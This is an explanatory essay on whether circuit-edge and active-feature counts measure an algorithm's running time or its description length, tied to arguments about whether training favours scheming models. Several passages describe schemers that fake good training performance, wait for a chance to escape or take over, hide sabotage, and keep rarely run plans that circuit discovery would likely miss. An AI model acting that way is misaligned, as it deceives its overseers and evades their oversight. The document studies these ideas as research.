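# Whether Counts of Circuit Edges and Active Features Measure a Network's Running Time or Its Description Length

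## Two costs of an algorithm, and why a dense network hides one of them

Counts of circuit edges and active features measure how much of a trained neural network a particular behaviour uses. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by stored values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Since people can learn very little from reading the weights, researchers try to isolate the part of the network that one behaviour depends on (such as closing a bracket or choosing the right pronoun) and report its size. They count the connections between components, called edges, or the features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that seem to stand for something.

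A count of circuit edges or active features seems to measure either an algorithm's running time or its description length, but it is not obvious which. These quantities matter to people who try to predict which goals an AI system will pick up in training. If training tends to settle on algorithms that are fast or short, then the running time or description length a goal requires is evidence about whether a model will end up with it.

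### Description length and running time

The description length of an algorithm is the number of bits needed to write it down. Its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes on an input. Often, one is small when the other is large. Suppose the task is to tell whether a number below one million is prime. A program that tries every divisor up to the square root fits in a few lines but may need close to a thousand divisions. A stored table with one bit for each number takes a million bits but needs only a single look-up.

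Running time can be total or serial. Total running time counts every step, while serial running time counts only the steps that have to wait for one another. If a thousand people each try one divisor at the same time, the total running time is a thousand divisions, but the serial running time is about one division plus the time to pool their answers. "Running time" without a qualifier means the total.

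Theorists have long combined length and time into a single score. The starting point is the simplicity prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. A prior is a weighting of hypotheses before any data come in, and here the hypotheses are computer programs that might have produced the data. Write ℓ(p) for the length of a program p in bits. The simplicity prior gives a string of data x the weight

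M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that print x.

The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the probability of producing program p by flipping a fair coin for each bit, so one extra bit halves the weight. The weight doesn't depend on running time, so a program that runs for a billion years counts as much as one of the same length that finishes at once. In *The Speed Prior*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the simplicity prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

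Leonid Levin's measure adds a charge for time. Write t(p, x) for the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Levin's complexity is

Kt(x) = the minimum over p of [ ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) ].

Levin's measure uses the logarithm of running time, so one extra bit of program length raises it as much as doubling the running time does. The measure is a score for the best program, not a prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) turned it into a prior by giving each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

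Schmidhuber's Speed Prior (in capitals, for his specific version) has a less direct definition. It rests on a procedure called FAST, which he had already described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and which runs all programs side by side in phases. In phase i, FAST takes every program of at most i bits and runs it for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber accordingly halves its weight:

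S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × [ Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs p that print x in phase i ], summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

A program of length ℓ that needs t steps first finishes in a phase numbered about ℓ + log₂ t, and that phase has weight 2^(−ℓ) / t. Within the phase, the program's own length contributes another factor of 2^(−ℓ). Each later phase adds half as much as the one before, which doubles the total. Filan and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the Speed Prior gives each program the weight 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x). Adding one bit to a program therefore lowers its weight as much as quadrupling its running time.

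A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^30 steps, about a billion. Program B, which does the same job, is 110 bits long and takes 2^15 steps, about 33,000.

| Measure | Weight of a program of length ℓ and time t | Speed-up that makes up for one extra bit | Which program comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | 2^(−ℓ) | No speed-up is enough | A, by a factor of 1,024 |
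| Levin's measure, as a prior | 2^(−ℓ) / t | Twofold | B, by a factor of 32 |
| Speed Prior | 2^(−2ℓ) / t | Fourfold | A, by a factor of 32 |

Despite its name, the Speed Prior favours the slower program here. Among programs of the same length, it makes one that takes twice as long half as likely, as the prior built on Levin's measure does, but it penalises length more heavily. So even in the theory the term comes from, "a bias toward speed" can mean different trade-offs between length and running time, and an argument that relies on such a bias has to specify the trade-off. Writers on AI safety use the lower-case "speed prior" more loosely. Paul Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, applies it to any training process that favours programs that use less computation.

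### The argument about schemers

A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means to a goal it holds beyond training. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives reasons for and against expecting such models. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, because it gives a model a reason to get through training unmodified and act on the goal later. Training that favors short descriptions could therefore lead to any of many schemers' goals, some of which may be very simple, whereas a model that directly wants what its trainers intended must have that specific goal. But a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It has to work out from its own goal that it should do well in training, check whether the time has come to escape or take over, and avoid getting caught if it sabotages anything in the meantime. Carlsmith reports, with some reservations, the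 common shorthand that schemers are "favored by simplicity but disfavored by speed".

An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), illustrates the tradeoff between program length and running time with short pseudocode. Its honest program stores a routine for finding the objective that training rewards, and runs it immediately. Its simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal, so in every episode it has to rediscover that passing training would serve this goal and then work out what passing requires. This makes the deceptive program shorter but slower. Which program the prior favors depends on whether it penalizes storing a fact less than deriving it again each time. The post tentatively offers the intuition that it usually does.

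Carlsmith cautions that the division may not hold up. If a network needs additional weights to do the extra reasoning, then scheming increases its description length as well as its running time. This seems right, but it is hard to settle without a way to measure either quantity inside an actual network. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised a broader objection in an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Belrose argued that Solomonoff's method is physically unrealisable and that nobody has shown why conclusions about it should carry over to gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, which works by a very different mechanism. Even if Belrose's objection goes too far, there is still a difficulty, because the priors above compare programs of different lengths and running times, while gradient descent compares different settings of the weights in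 one network, whose size the designers chose before training began.

### What a forward pass costs

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass produces a prediction for the next token, a word or a piece of one. Most of the computation in a pass is multiplication by weights.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights, because each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Each time the layer runs, it does 1,000,000 multiplications and about as many additions. If one behaviour depends on 500 of these weights and another on 500,000, the hardware still does the same million multiplications for each. It multiplies by weights that don't affect the result and, in the ordinary implementation, even by weights that are exactly zero. A network that multiplies by every weight on every input, whether or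 not the result matters, is called a dense network.

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts two operations per weight for each token in a forward pass, one multiplication and one addition. By that rule, a dense model with 10 billion weights does about 20 billion operations per token, regardless of what the text says. The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, by which the model compares each token with the others in the text. The work in that part grows with the length of the text but doesn't depend on what the model is working out about it. The chapter estimates that, for a model whose internal vectors have around 8,000 entries, this part becomes the larger share of the work only beyond about 64,000 tokens.

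The number of serial steps in a dense network's forward pass, like the total number of operations, does not depend on the network's behaviour. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* points out that total operations are a poor guide to how long a pass takes, because hardware does much of the work in parallel. The layers must still run in order, since each needs the output of the one before, but the number of layers is the same for every input, as is the number of weights. If a schemer's extra reasoning fits inside a single pass at all, that pass takes exactly as long as it would have without the reasoning.

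In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, and a small router sends each token to a few of them, typically two. Different tokens use different weights, but the number of blocks per token stays the same, so the amount of computation per pass barely changes. The exceptions to this nearly fixed running time are models that can stop early, skip layers, or loop through the same layers a variable number of times. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with most large language models, which "allocate a fixed amount of computation to every token". Its experimental system, ANIRA, loops a shared block of layers and includes a small module that sets the number of loops for each token. Running time therefore varies with the task, and training pushes against it through a term in the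 objective that penalises the expected number of loops. During training, however, ANIRA runs the maximum number of loops for every token and freezes the tokens that have finished, so it saves computation only when people use the model.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are a more familiar case. Each written token takes another forward pass, so a longer train of thought takes more time even if every pass is dense. It is doubtful that this brings back a meaningful speed penalty on scheming. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) guesses that speed does not matter for reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because their training leaves so much slack that even a mild penalty on length would probably not remove scheming that was already there.

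### Width measures and depth measures

Comparing the cost of two behaviours within one dense pass requires a quantity that differs between them, and researchers have used two kinds of substitute. A width measure counts the parts that a behaviour uses (edges, weights or features) across all layers, regardless of the order in which they act. A depth measure is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. For the two behaviours in the layer described above, a width measure based on weights gives 500 and 500,000, although the hardware does a million multiplications for each.

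Engineers also use "width" for the number of units in a single layer, which is different from what a width measure counts. A behaviour that uses 10 edges in each of 30 layers scores 300 on a width measure, whether the layers have 100 units or 10,000. A behaviour that uses 150 edges in each of two layers also scores 300. If the edges link up from one layer to the next, a depth measure distinguishes the two behaviours, because the first has a chain of 30 steps and the second has a chain of two.

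Depth measures have a fairly clear relation to serial running time, but width measures are harder to classify. If someone extracts the 500 relevant weights from the layer and runs them alone, the resulting program does 500 multiplications, so the count looks like a total running time. But writing down the behaviour also requires listing those 500 weights, which makes the count look like a description length. Published sources use both interpretations. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of his report, Carlsmith proposes "parameter simplicity", by which an algorithm is simpler if the network uses fewer parameters to encode it. Evan Hubinger, in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), treats the size of a circuit as a matter of speed, though a commenter on that post replied that networks of equal depth all have about the same speed.

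Does a count of edges or active features measure the running time of the algorithm inside a network, its description length, or both? The answer matters for the argument about schemers. Suppose researchers found a schemer and counted 10,000 extra edges behind its instrumental reasoning. If those edges measure running time, they are a speed penalty, to be weighed against the advantage of a simpler goal according to how much training favors speed relative to simplicity. If they measure description length, they reduce that advantage directly, and no such weighting is needed.

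## How circuit edges and active features are counted

Researchers get an edge count by cutting connections in a network until a behaviour breaks. They get a feature count by training a separate model that rewrites the network's activity as a short list of features. Both procedures involve choices that can change the result severalfold.

### Counting edges

A network circuit is a subset of a trained network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when researchers ablate the rest. Ablating a part means overwriting its activity with values that carry no information about the current input. Before counting anything, researchers must choose a task, a graph of the network, an ablation method and a threshold for how much damage they will accept.

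*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) uses a copying task. The input is five random words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. (After A B C D … A B C, the right answer is D.) The nodes of the paper's graph are large components, either attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, or MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a shared vector that later components read, and each such link from one component to a later one is an edge.

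To ablate an edge, the team prepares a corrupted copy of the prompt in which random words replace the repeated five, so that nothing indicates which word to copy. It then runs the model on the original prompt but sends the value from the corrupted prompt along that one edge. An algorithm called ACDC tests each edge in turn and permanently removes it if ablating it changes the model's output by less than a threshold τ. ACDC measures this change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The edge count is the number of edges that remain.

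The team extracted circuits from five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It used five sets of prompts, four with words from different frequency bands and one that mixed the bands. It ran each extraction three times, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The last column below gives the average share multiplied by the size of the graph.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Share that ACDC kept | Edges kept, roughly |
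|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,400 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,500 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 900 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,300 |

Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy on the task to zero in 69 of the 75 cases. In the four larger models, each circuit alone recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

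The share of edges falls as models grow, except at Pythia-1b, but the absolute number is over five times higher in the largest model than in the smallest. Pythia-1b is an exception because it has 16 layers of 8 heads, while Pythia-410m has 24 layers of 16 heads. Pythia-1b's graph therefore has about an eighth as many edges, although the model has more than twice as many parameters. Its heads are also bigger. If the heads in a layer divide the attention weights equally, a head in Pythia-1b has about 2.1 million weights and a head in Pythia-410m about 260,000. The 900 edges in Pythia-1b need not be a shorter or faster algorithm than the 3,500 in Pythia-410m, because each edge connects two large blocks and the count omits whatever happens inside them.

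### How the threshold and the prompts change the count

Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step up or down from the threshold they chose changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, so the count for Pythia-1.4b could have been about 1,000 edges or about 5,000. Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between a small circuit and a faithful one, and no threshold is the correct one.

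The choice of prompts had a smaller effect on circuit size. In Pythia-410m, ACDC kept 4.9% of the edges for the least common words and 4.1% for the most common. Changing the prompts greatly changed which edges ACDC kept, but so did running it again. In Pythia-1.4b, two extractions from the same frequency band shared on average only 38% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 37%. These differences seem to mean little, because edges that ACDC selected for only one band helped 81% to 97% as much on the other bands as on that one. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one circuit from a large class of circuits that do the same job. This matters if the list of edges is treated as a description length, because specifying any member of a large class takes fewer bits than specifying a particular one.

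The edge count also depends on the search method. In the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG, which ranks edges by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the top ones, recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy at circuit sizes where ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. A researcher using EAP-IG would presumably need a much larger circuit for the same behaviour. Many studies also test more edges than they report, because they keep every outgoing edge of any component that appears in the circuit. In the Pythia experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

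### Four kinds of minimal circuit

People often describe the result of this procedure as the minimal circuit for a task, but ACDC is greedy: it considers one edge at a time. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four things that "minimal" can mean and prove which of them different search procedures reach. They illustrate the definitions with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

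v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal terms cancel. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example | Nodes |
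|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some node whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | v₁ | 1 |

In this example, a greedy search that removes one node at a time can remove v₆, which does nothing. It can't remove v₁, because the remaining nodes would cancel to 0, and it can't remove any of the other four, because each would leave its twin uncancelled. The search therefore stops at five nodes, whatever order it tries them in and however many passes it makes, even though one node would be enough.

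Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass always visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests then grows with the square of the number of components. Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the cardinally minimal circuit, which is usually the one meant in theoretical arguments about "the smallest circuit" for a task. A measured edge count therefore gives only an upper bound on that circuit's size.

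### Circuits made of single weights

In a finer graph, an edge can be a single weight. Circuits drawn this way in an ordinary network are too large to follow, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A node in their circuits is one neuron or one channel (a single entry of an internal vector), and an edge is one nonzero weight.

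The models learned from Python code, and the team wrote 20 simple tasks for them. For each task, an optimiser switched off as many nodes as it could, freezing them at their average activity, while keeping the model's loss, a measure of its error, at 0.15. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, another separates single from double, and an attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The circuit for deciding whether a list is nested, which the researchers trimmed by hand, has 7 nodes and 4 edges. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

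The 9 edges for quotation marks and the 2,300 edges for copying a word in Pythia-1.4b cannot be used to compare how simple the two behaviours are, because the counts come from different models and define an edge differently. An edge is a single weight in the first count and a link between blocks of many thousands or millions of weights in the second.

Even for a fixed model and graph, the count depends on how nodes are ablated. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on short English stories, found circuits of about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she" when it set the ablated nodes to zero. Freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have given circuits of around 100 nodes. Circuits also grew a lot when the replication stopped a normalisation step from rescaling the pruned model's activity. That step can amplify a weak signal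 from a few surviving nodes until it dominates the output.

A more serious worry is that pruning can build a mechanism the model does not use. In the replication, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Another test pruned one model 100 times on sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences. A commenter who works on decomposing weights suggested that this happens because a search through a large graph can choose which nodes to ablate so that the side effects cancel in a way that solves the task. So the count may be too high because a greedy search got stuck, or too low because the circuit takes a shortcut the network itself does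 not use. However, the nonsense task did require three times as many nodes as the real one.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains hard. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues therefore start from an existing dense model and replace a weight matrix W with a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They applied the method to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

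Yan and colleagues count units and edges separately, because a circuit with fewer units can have more edges. Ten units with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs each have 20,000 edges in total, while a hundred units with 20 inputs and 20 outputs each have 4,000. As a control, the team factorised one GPT-2 matrix in two other ways that reproduce it exactly but leave the factors dense. Circuits in these versions needed more edges than in the sparse version to preserve the same behaviour. An edge count therefore depends on how the weights are represented as well as on the function they compute.

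A count of individual weights is fairly easy to convert into bits. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, an exact calculation gives about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight for the locations, and the values take additional bits. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, include a similar penalty in training. Their networks learn a small curve for each edge instead of a weight, and the training objective adds (log n)/n for each edge that stays open, where n is the number of data points. They derive this penalty from the principle that the best model minimises the total bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. Their networks can also learn to end at an earlier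 layer, and the objective penalises each layer in proportion to the probability that the network will use it. This penalty still measures description length, although it resembles an expected running time, because the probability concerns which architecture to keep, not which inputs arrive, and training drives it toward 0 or 1.

### Counting active features

A single neuron in a dense network often responds to many unrelated things. To get cleaner units, researchers train a sparse dictionary, most often a sparse autoencoder. It takes the vector x of activations at one point in the network, gives each of D features a score, keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the K surviving feature directions:

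x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec.

Here W_enc and W_dec are the dictionary's learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are its learned offsets, and TopK keeps the K largest scores. A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it approximates a step of computation. In both, a feature is active on a given input if its score is nonzero.

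In a dictionary of this kind, the researcher chooses K, and every token has exactly K active features. The count is therefore the same whether the model is closing a bracket or planning a fraud. Some variants fix only the average over a batch of tokens, so the count can vary from token to token. To compare behaviours, researchers have to ablate features and find the ones that each behaviour needs, as they do with edges.

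"The number of features" can mean the size of the dictionary, the number of features active on one input, or the number used across all inputs. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a language model trained on children's stories in which the sparse step is part of the network and the neurons play the role of dictionary features. The model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and only 8 neurons per layer can be active on a token. The dictionary size is therefore 5 × 8,192 = 40,960, and the number active on one token is at most 5 × 8 = 40. Over the whole validation text, 3.5% of the neurons practically never fired, which leaves about 39,500 in use across all inputs. A circuit is smaller still. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability, and the median over further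 prompts was 12.

Active features do have a direct connection to description length. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 64 are active. Since 65,536 = 2¹⁶, naming one feature takes 16 bits and an ordered list of 64 takes 1,024. But the order doesn't matter, and there are about 2²⁹⁶ ways to order 64 items, so an efficient code saves 296 bits:

log₂ (65,536 choose 64) ≈ 1,024 − 296 = 728 bits.

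Storing the feature magnitudes at 8 bits each adds 512 bits, for a total of 1,240. If the original vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits, writing it out takes 65,536 bits, about 53 times as many. However, the feature code only approximates the vector, and decoding it requires the dictionary, whose decoding matrix has 65,536 × 4,096 ≈ 268 million numbers.

The 728 bits describe which features are active at one point in the network on one token. They don't measure the length of the algorithm that produced the activations or the time it took to run. The network computed the vector by dense multiplication, which takes the same amount of computation whatever the result. If 32 features were active instead of 64, identifying them would take only about 394 bits, but the network would run no faster. Running the dictionary wouldn't save much time either. Finding the 64 largest scores requires computing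 all 65,536, at 4,096 multiplications each, or about 268 million in total. Rebuilding the vector from those 64 features takes only 64 × 4,096 ≈ 262,000 multiplications.

A dictionary's features also may not closely match the parts that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in a model whose true units are known. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, with the correct dictionary size and K, and compared the learned directions with the true ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. Cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of several layers at once, can also misrepresent how the network reaches an answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that they can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same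 answer.

Edges between features are also hard to count. According to work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, two features that never interact on real data can still have a large weight between them, as a side effect of representing many features in few dimensions. A count based on weights alone would include these useless edges. Researchers may often not need dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

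### From activations to the computation

Lee Sharkey, who did early work on sparse autoencoders, said in an interview with Daniel Filan (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*) that they are used to find a short description of a set of activations, which are the results of computations. Sharkey and colleagues wanted a short description of the computations themselves, so they decomposed the weights instead.

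Their method joins all the network's weights into one vector and looks for component vectors that add up to it. As few components as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple, which the team defines by rank. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one is the product of a column and a row, so storing it takes 2,000 numbers and applying it takes about 2,000 multiplications, instead of a million of each. Low rank therefore reduces both description length and potential running time. Sharkey calls the definition reasonable but says the team is not fully happy with it.

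Each training step runs the network twice. After the first run, the method estimates from gradients how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the k most important components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original.

Filan asked why the method should minimise the number of components used per input rather than the total used across all inputs. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5, and another uses 2, 4 and 6. The count per input is three and the total is six. If the second input used 1, 4 and 6 instead, the count per input would still be three but the total would be five. Sharkey replied that the aim is in fact to minimise the total, and that training on many inputs should favour components that several inputs can share. Filan could not see which part of the objective would cause this. They settled on the explanation that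 the components have to imitate what the network really does, so if the network uses the same machinery on both inputs, the separate components will merge. This explanation assumes that there is a fact about which machinery the network shares, and Sharkey was undecided about whether there is one.

The exchange matters beyond this one method because the two counts correspond to different resources. The description length of the decomposed network depends on the total number of components, since each has to be written down once. If the machine running the network can skip the components an input doesn't need, the running time depends only on the number used per input. In the example, sharing component 1 would shorten the description by one component but save no time.

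### When a count per input tracks running time

A dense network performs every multiplication on every input, including multiplications by zero, so a per-input count can track its running time only if the network or the hardware is changed to skip some of them. A zero weight is zero on every input, so there is no need to store its value or multiply by it, which can make the network both shorter to describe and faster to run. A zero activation can also save time, because the multiplications that would have used it can be skipped. It doesn't shorten the description, because the activation may be nonzero on the next input and the weights it multiplies must stay in storage.

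Mixture-of-experts models are built to exploit zeros of the second kind. A layer might have 64 blocks of 10 million weights each, with a router that sends every token to two of them. The layer then has 640 million parameters, of which 20 million are active for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 40 million operations instead of 1.28 billion. To choose the blocks, the router scores all 64 against a vector of 4,096 entries, which takes about 262,000 multiplications, around 1% of the number in the two chosen blocks. Korznikov and colleagues note that such designs routinely make the MLP layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional rise in computation. For these models, active parameters are a good guide to running time, and total parameters are a good guide to the length of the stored program.

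Because every token uses the same number of blocks, the active count is useful for comparing models but not behaviours. It would track a behaviour's running time only if the router could send harder tokens to more blocks.

The network of Korznikov and colleagues shows why the computation needed to choose the active neurons matters. Each MLP block scores all 8,192 neurons to select the 8 it keeps, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications with internal vectors of 256 entries. The second half of the block then needs only 8 × 256 = 2,048 multiplications if the hardware skips the inactive neurons, which saves about half the block's work. Going from 8 active neurons to 4 would save only another 1,024 multiplications, so halving the number of active features would barely change the running time.

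Zeros among the weights don't automatically save time. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply whole tiles of numbers at once, and these units can't skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 chip of about 989 trillion operations per second on these units and about 60 trillion on its other units. They found that the slower units, which can skip individual zeros, finish sooner when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. The fast units can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, two in every group of four, but this at most doubles the speed. A chip that skips zero weights still multiplies by every nonzero weight in the model, including those outside the circuit for the behaviour in question. A circuit's edge count therefore measures running time only if someone extracts the circuit and runs it alone, or if the hardware can also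 skip whatever is inactive on the current input.

### Mechanisms that rarely run

The total and the average per input differ most for a mechanism that rarely runs. Suppose a network's mechanisms have a million edges in total, and an average input uses 50,000 of them. Training then adds a mechanism with 10,000 new edges that runs on one input in a million. The total rises by 1%, to 1,010,000, while the average per input rises by 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 edges, to 50,000.01. Adding the mechanism would therefore noticeably increase a penalty on the total but have almost no effect on a penalty on the average.

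If recognising when to run the mechanism takes another 100 edges, and these are active on every input, they add 100 to the average, which is 10,000 times as much as the mechanism itself adds. A schemer's check for whether the time has come to act would therefore raise a per-input count far more than its stored plan for what to do next, which would add almost nothing.

Circuit discovery would probably miss such a plan. Makou and colleagues extracted each circuit from 1,050 prompts. If a mechanism runs on one input in a million, the chance that it runs on any of 1,050 randomly chosen inputs is about 0.1%. Even if it ran once, its effect on the output, averaged over all the prompts, could easily fall below the threshold. A total from circuit discovery covers only the prompts that the researchers chose.

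Researchers can also look for rarely used parts by starting from the weights instead of from a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from MLP layers and recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed. One weight, in a model trained on stories, mattered mainly around words like "called" and "shouted". The researchers then used a language model to propose a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model passed the strictest version of this test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Such records could in principle give both counts, since they show how many weights ever matter and how often each one does. But the method can only find uses that occur in the text, and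 it did not produce a reliable rule for most weights, even in the sparse models.

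## Circuit size is a description length and a running time at once

The size of a Boolean circuit, a measure from complexity theory, resembles the edge count but is defined much more precisely. A Boolean circuit works on single bits and is made of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its only input. Wires carry the output of one gate to others, never in a loop. *Lecture 1* of a course on circuit complexity (Rossman and Li, 2019) defines a circuit's size as its number of AND and OR gates, and its depth as the largest number of those gates on any path from an input to the output. Counting wires instead, as edge counts do, changes the size by at most a factor of two. This precision lets theorists prove how circuit size relates to description length and running time.

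### Writing a circuit down and running it

To write down a circuit of T gates, number the gates and list, for each one, its type and the two gates that feed it. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, uses this to count circuits. There are three types of gate and at most T choices for each of two inputs, so each gate has at most 3T² options and there are at most (3T²)^T circuits of T gates. Picking out one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so any circuit of T gates fits in about

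T · log₂(3T²) bits.

For 1,000 gates that is about 21.5 bits per gate, or 21,500 bits in total. For a million gates it is 41.4 bits per gate, or 41.4 million bits. These figures are higher than necessary because the numbering of the gates is arbitrary, and a code that ignored it could save up to about 8,500 of the 21,500 bits.

Jacot uses the number of possible circuits to show how well a small circuit generalizes. A circuit may fit N training examples by luck, but this is less likely when there are fewer circuits to choose from. The resulting bound on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data grows with the square root of T log(3T²) / N. The argument depends only on the number of possible circuits, not on how long each gate takes to run, so T serves purely as a description length.

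But T is also a running time, because a computer that works through the list in order evaluates each of the T gates once. Like a dense network, it does the same work for every input. Fetching the right bits adds some overhead. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) describes an algorithm by Nicholas Pippenger that evaluates a circuit of s gates in time proportional to s log² s on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

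### Turning a program into a circuit

In its simplest form, a Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that, at each step, reads one cell, rewrites it and moves at most one cell to the left or right. To turn t steps of the machine into a circuit, Rossman and Li suggest a grid with a row for each step and a column for each cell. The content of a cell after a step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step. A fixed number of gates can therefore compute each square of the grid, and the circuit has a number of gates proportional to t².

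Most of these gates only copy an unchanged cell, since the machine rewrites just one cell per step. The circuit still needs them because its wiring is fixed before the input arrives and must work wherever the head might be. Pippenger and Michael Fischer cut the number of gates to about t log t. Shalunov reproduces Michal Koucký's simpler proof, which builds the circuit from smaller copies of itself.

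Koucký's circuit takes a strip of t cells, with the head somewhere in the middle third, and advances the machine by t/3 steps. It does so in three rounds of t/9 steps each:

1. It divides the strip into nine equal blocks and finds the block that contains the head.
2. It moves that block and its two neighbours to the front of the strip.
3. It runs a circuit of the same kind, built for t/3 cells, on those three blocks.
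4. It moves the three blocks back.

A block is t/9 cells long, so the head can't leave the three blocks during a round. Finding and moving the blocks takes a number of gates proportional to t. If s(t) is the size of the whole circuit and c is a constant, then

s(t) = 3 · s(t/3) + c·t.

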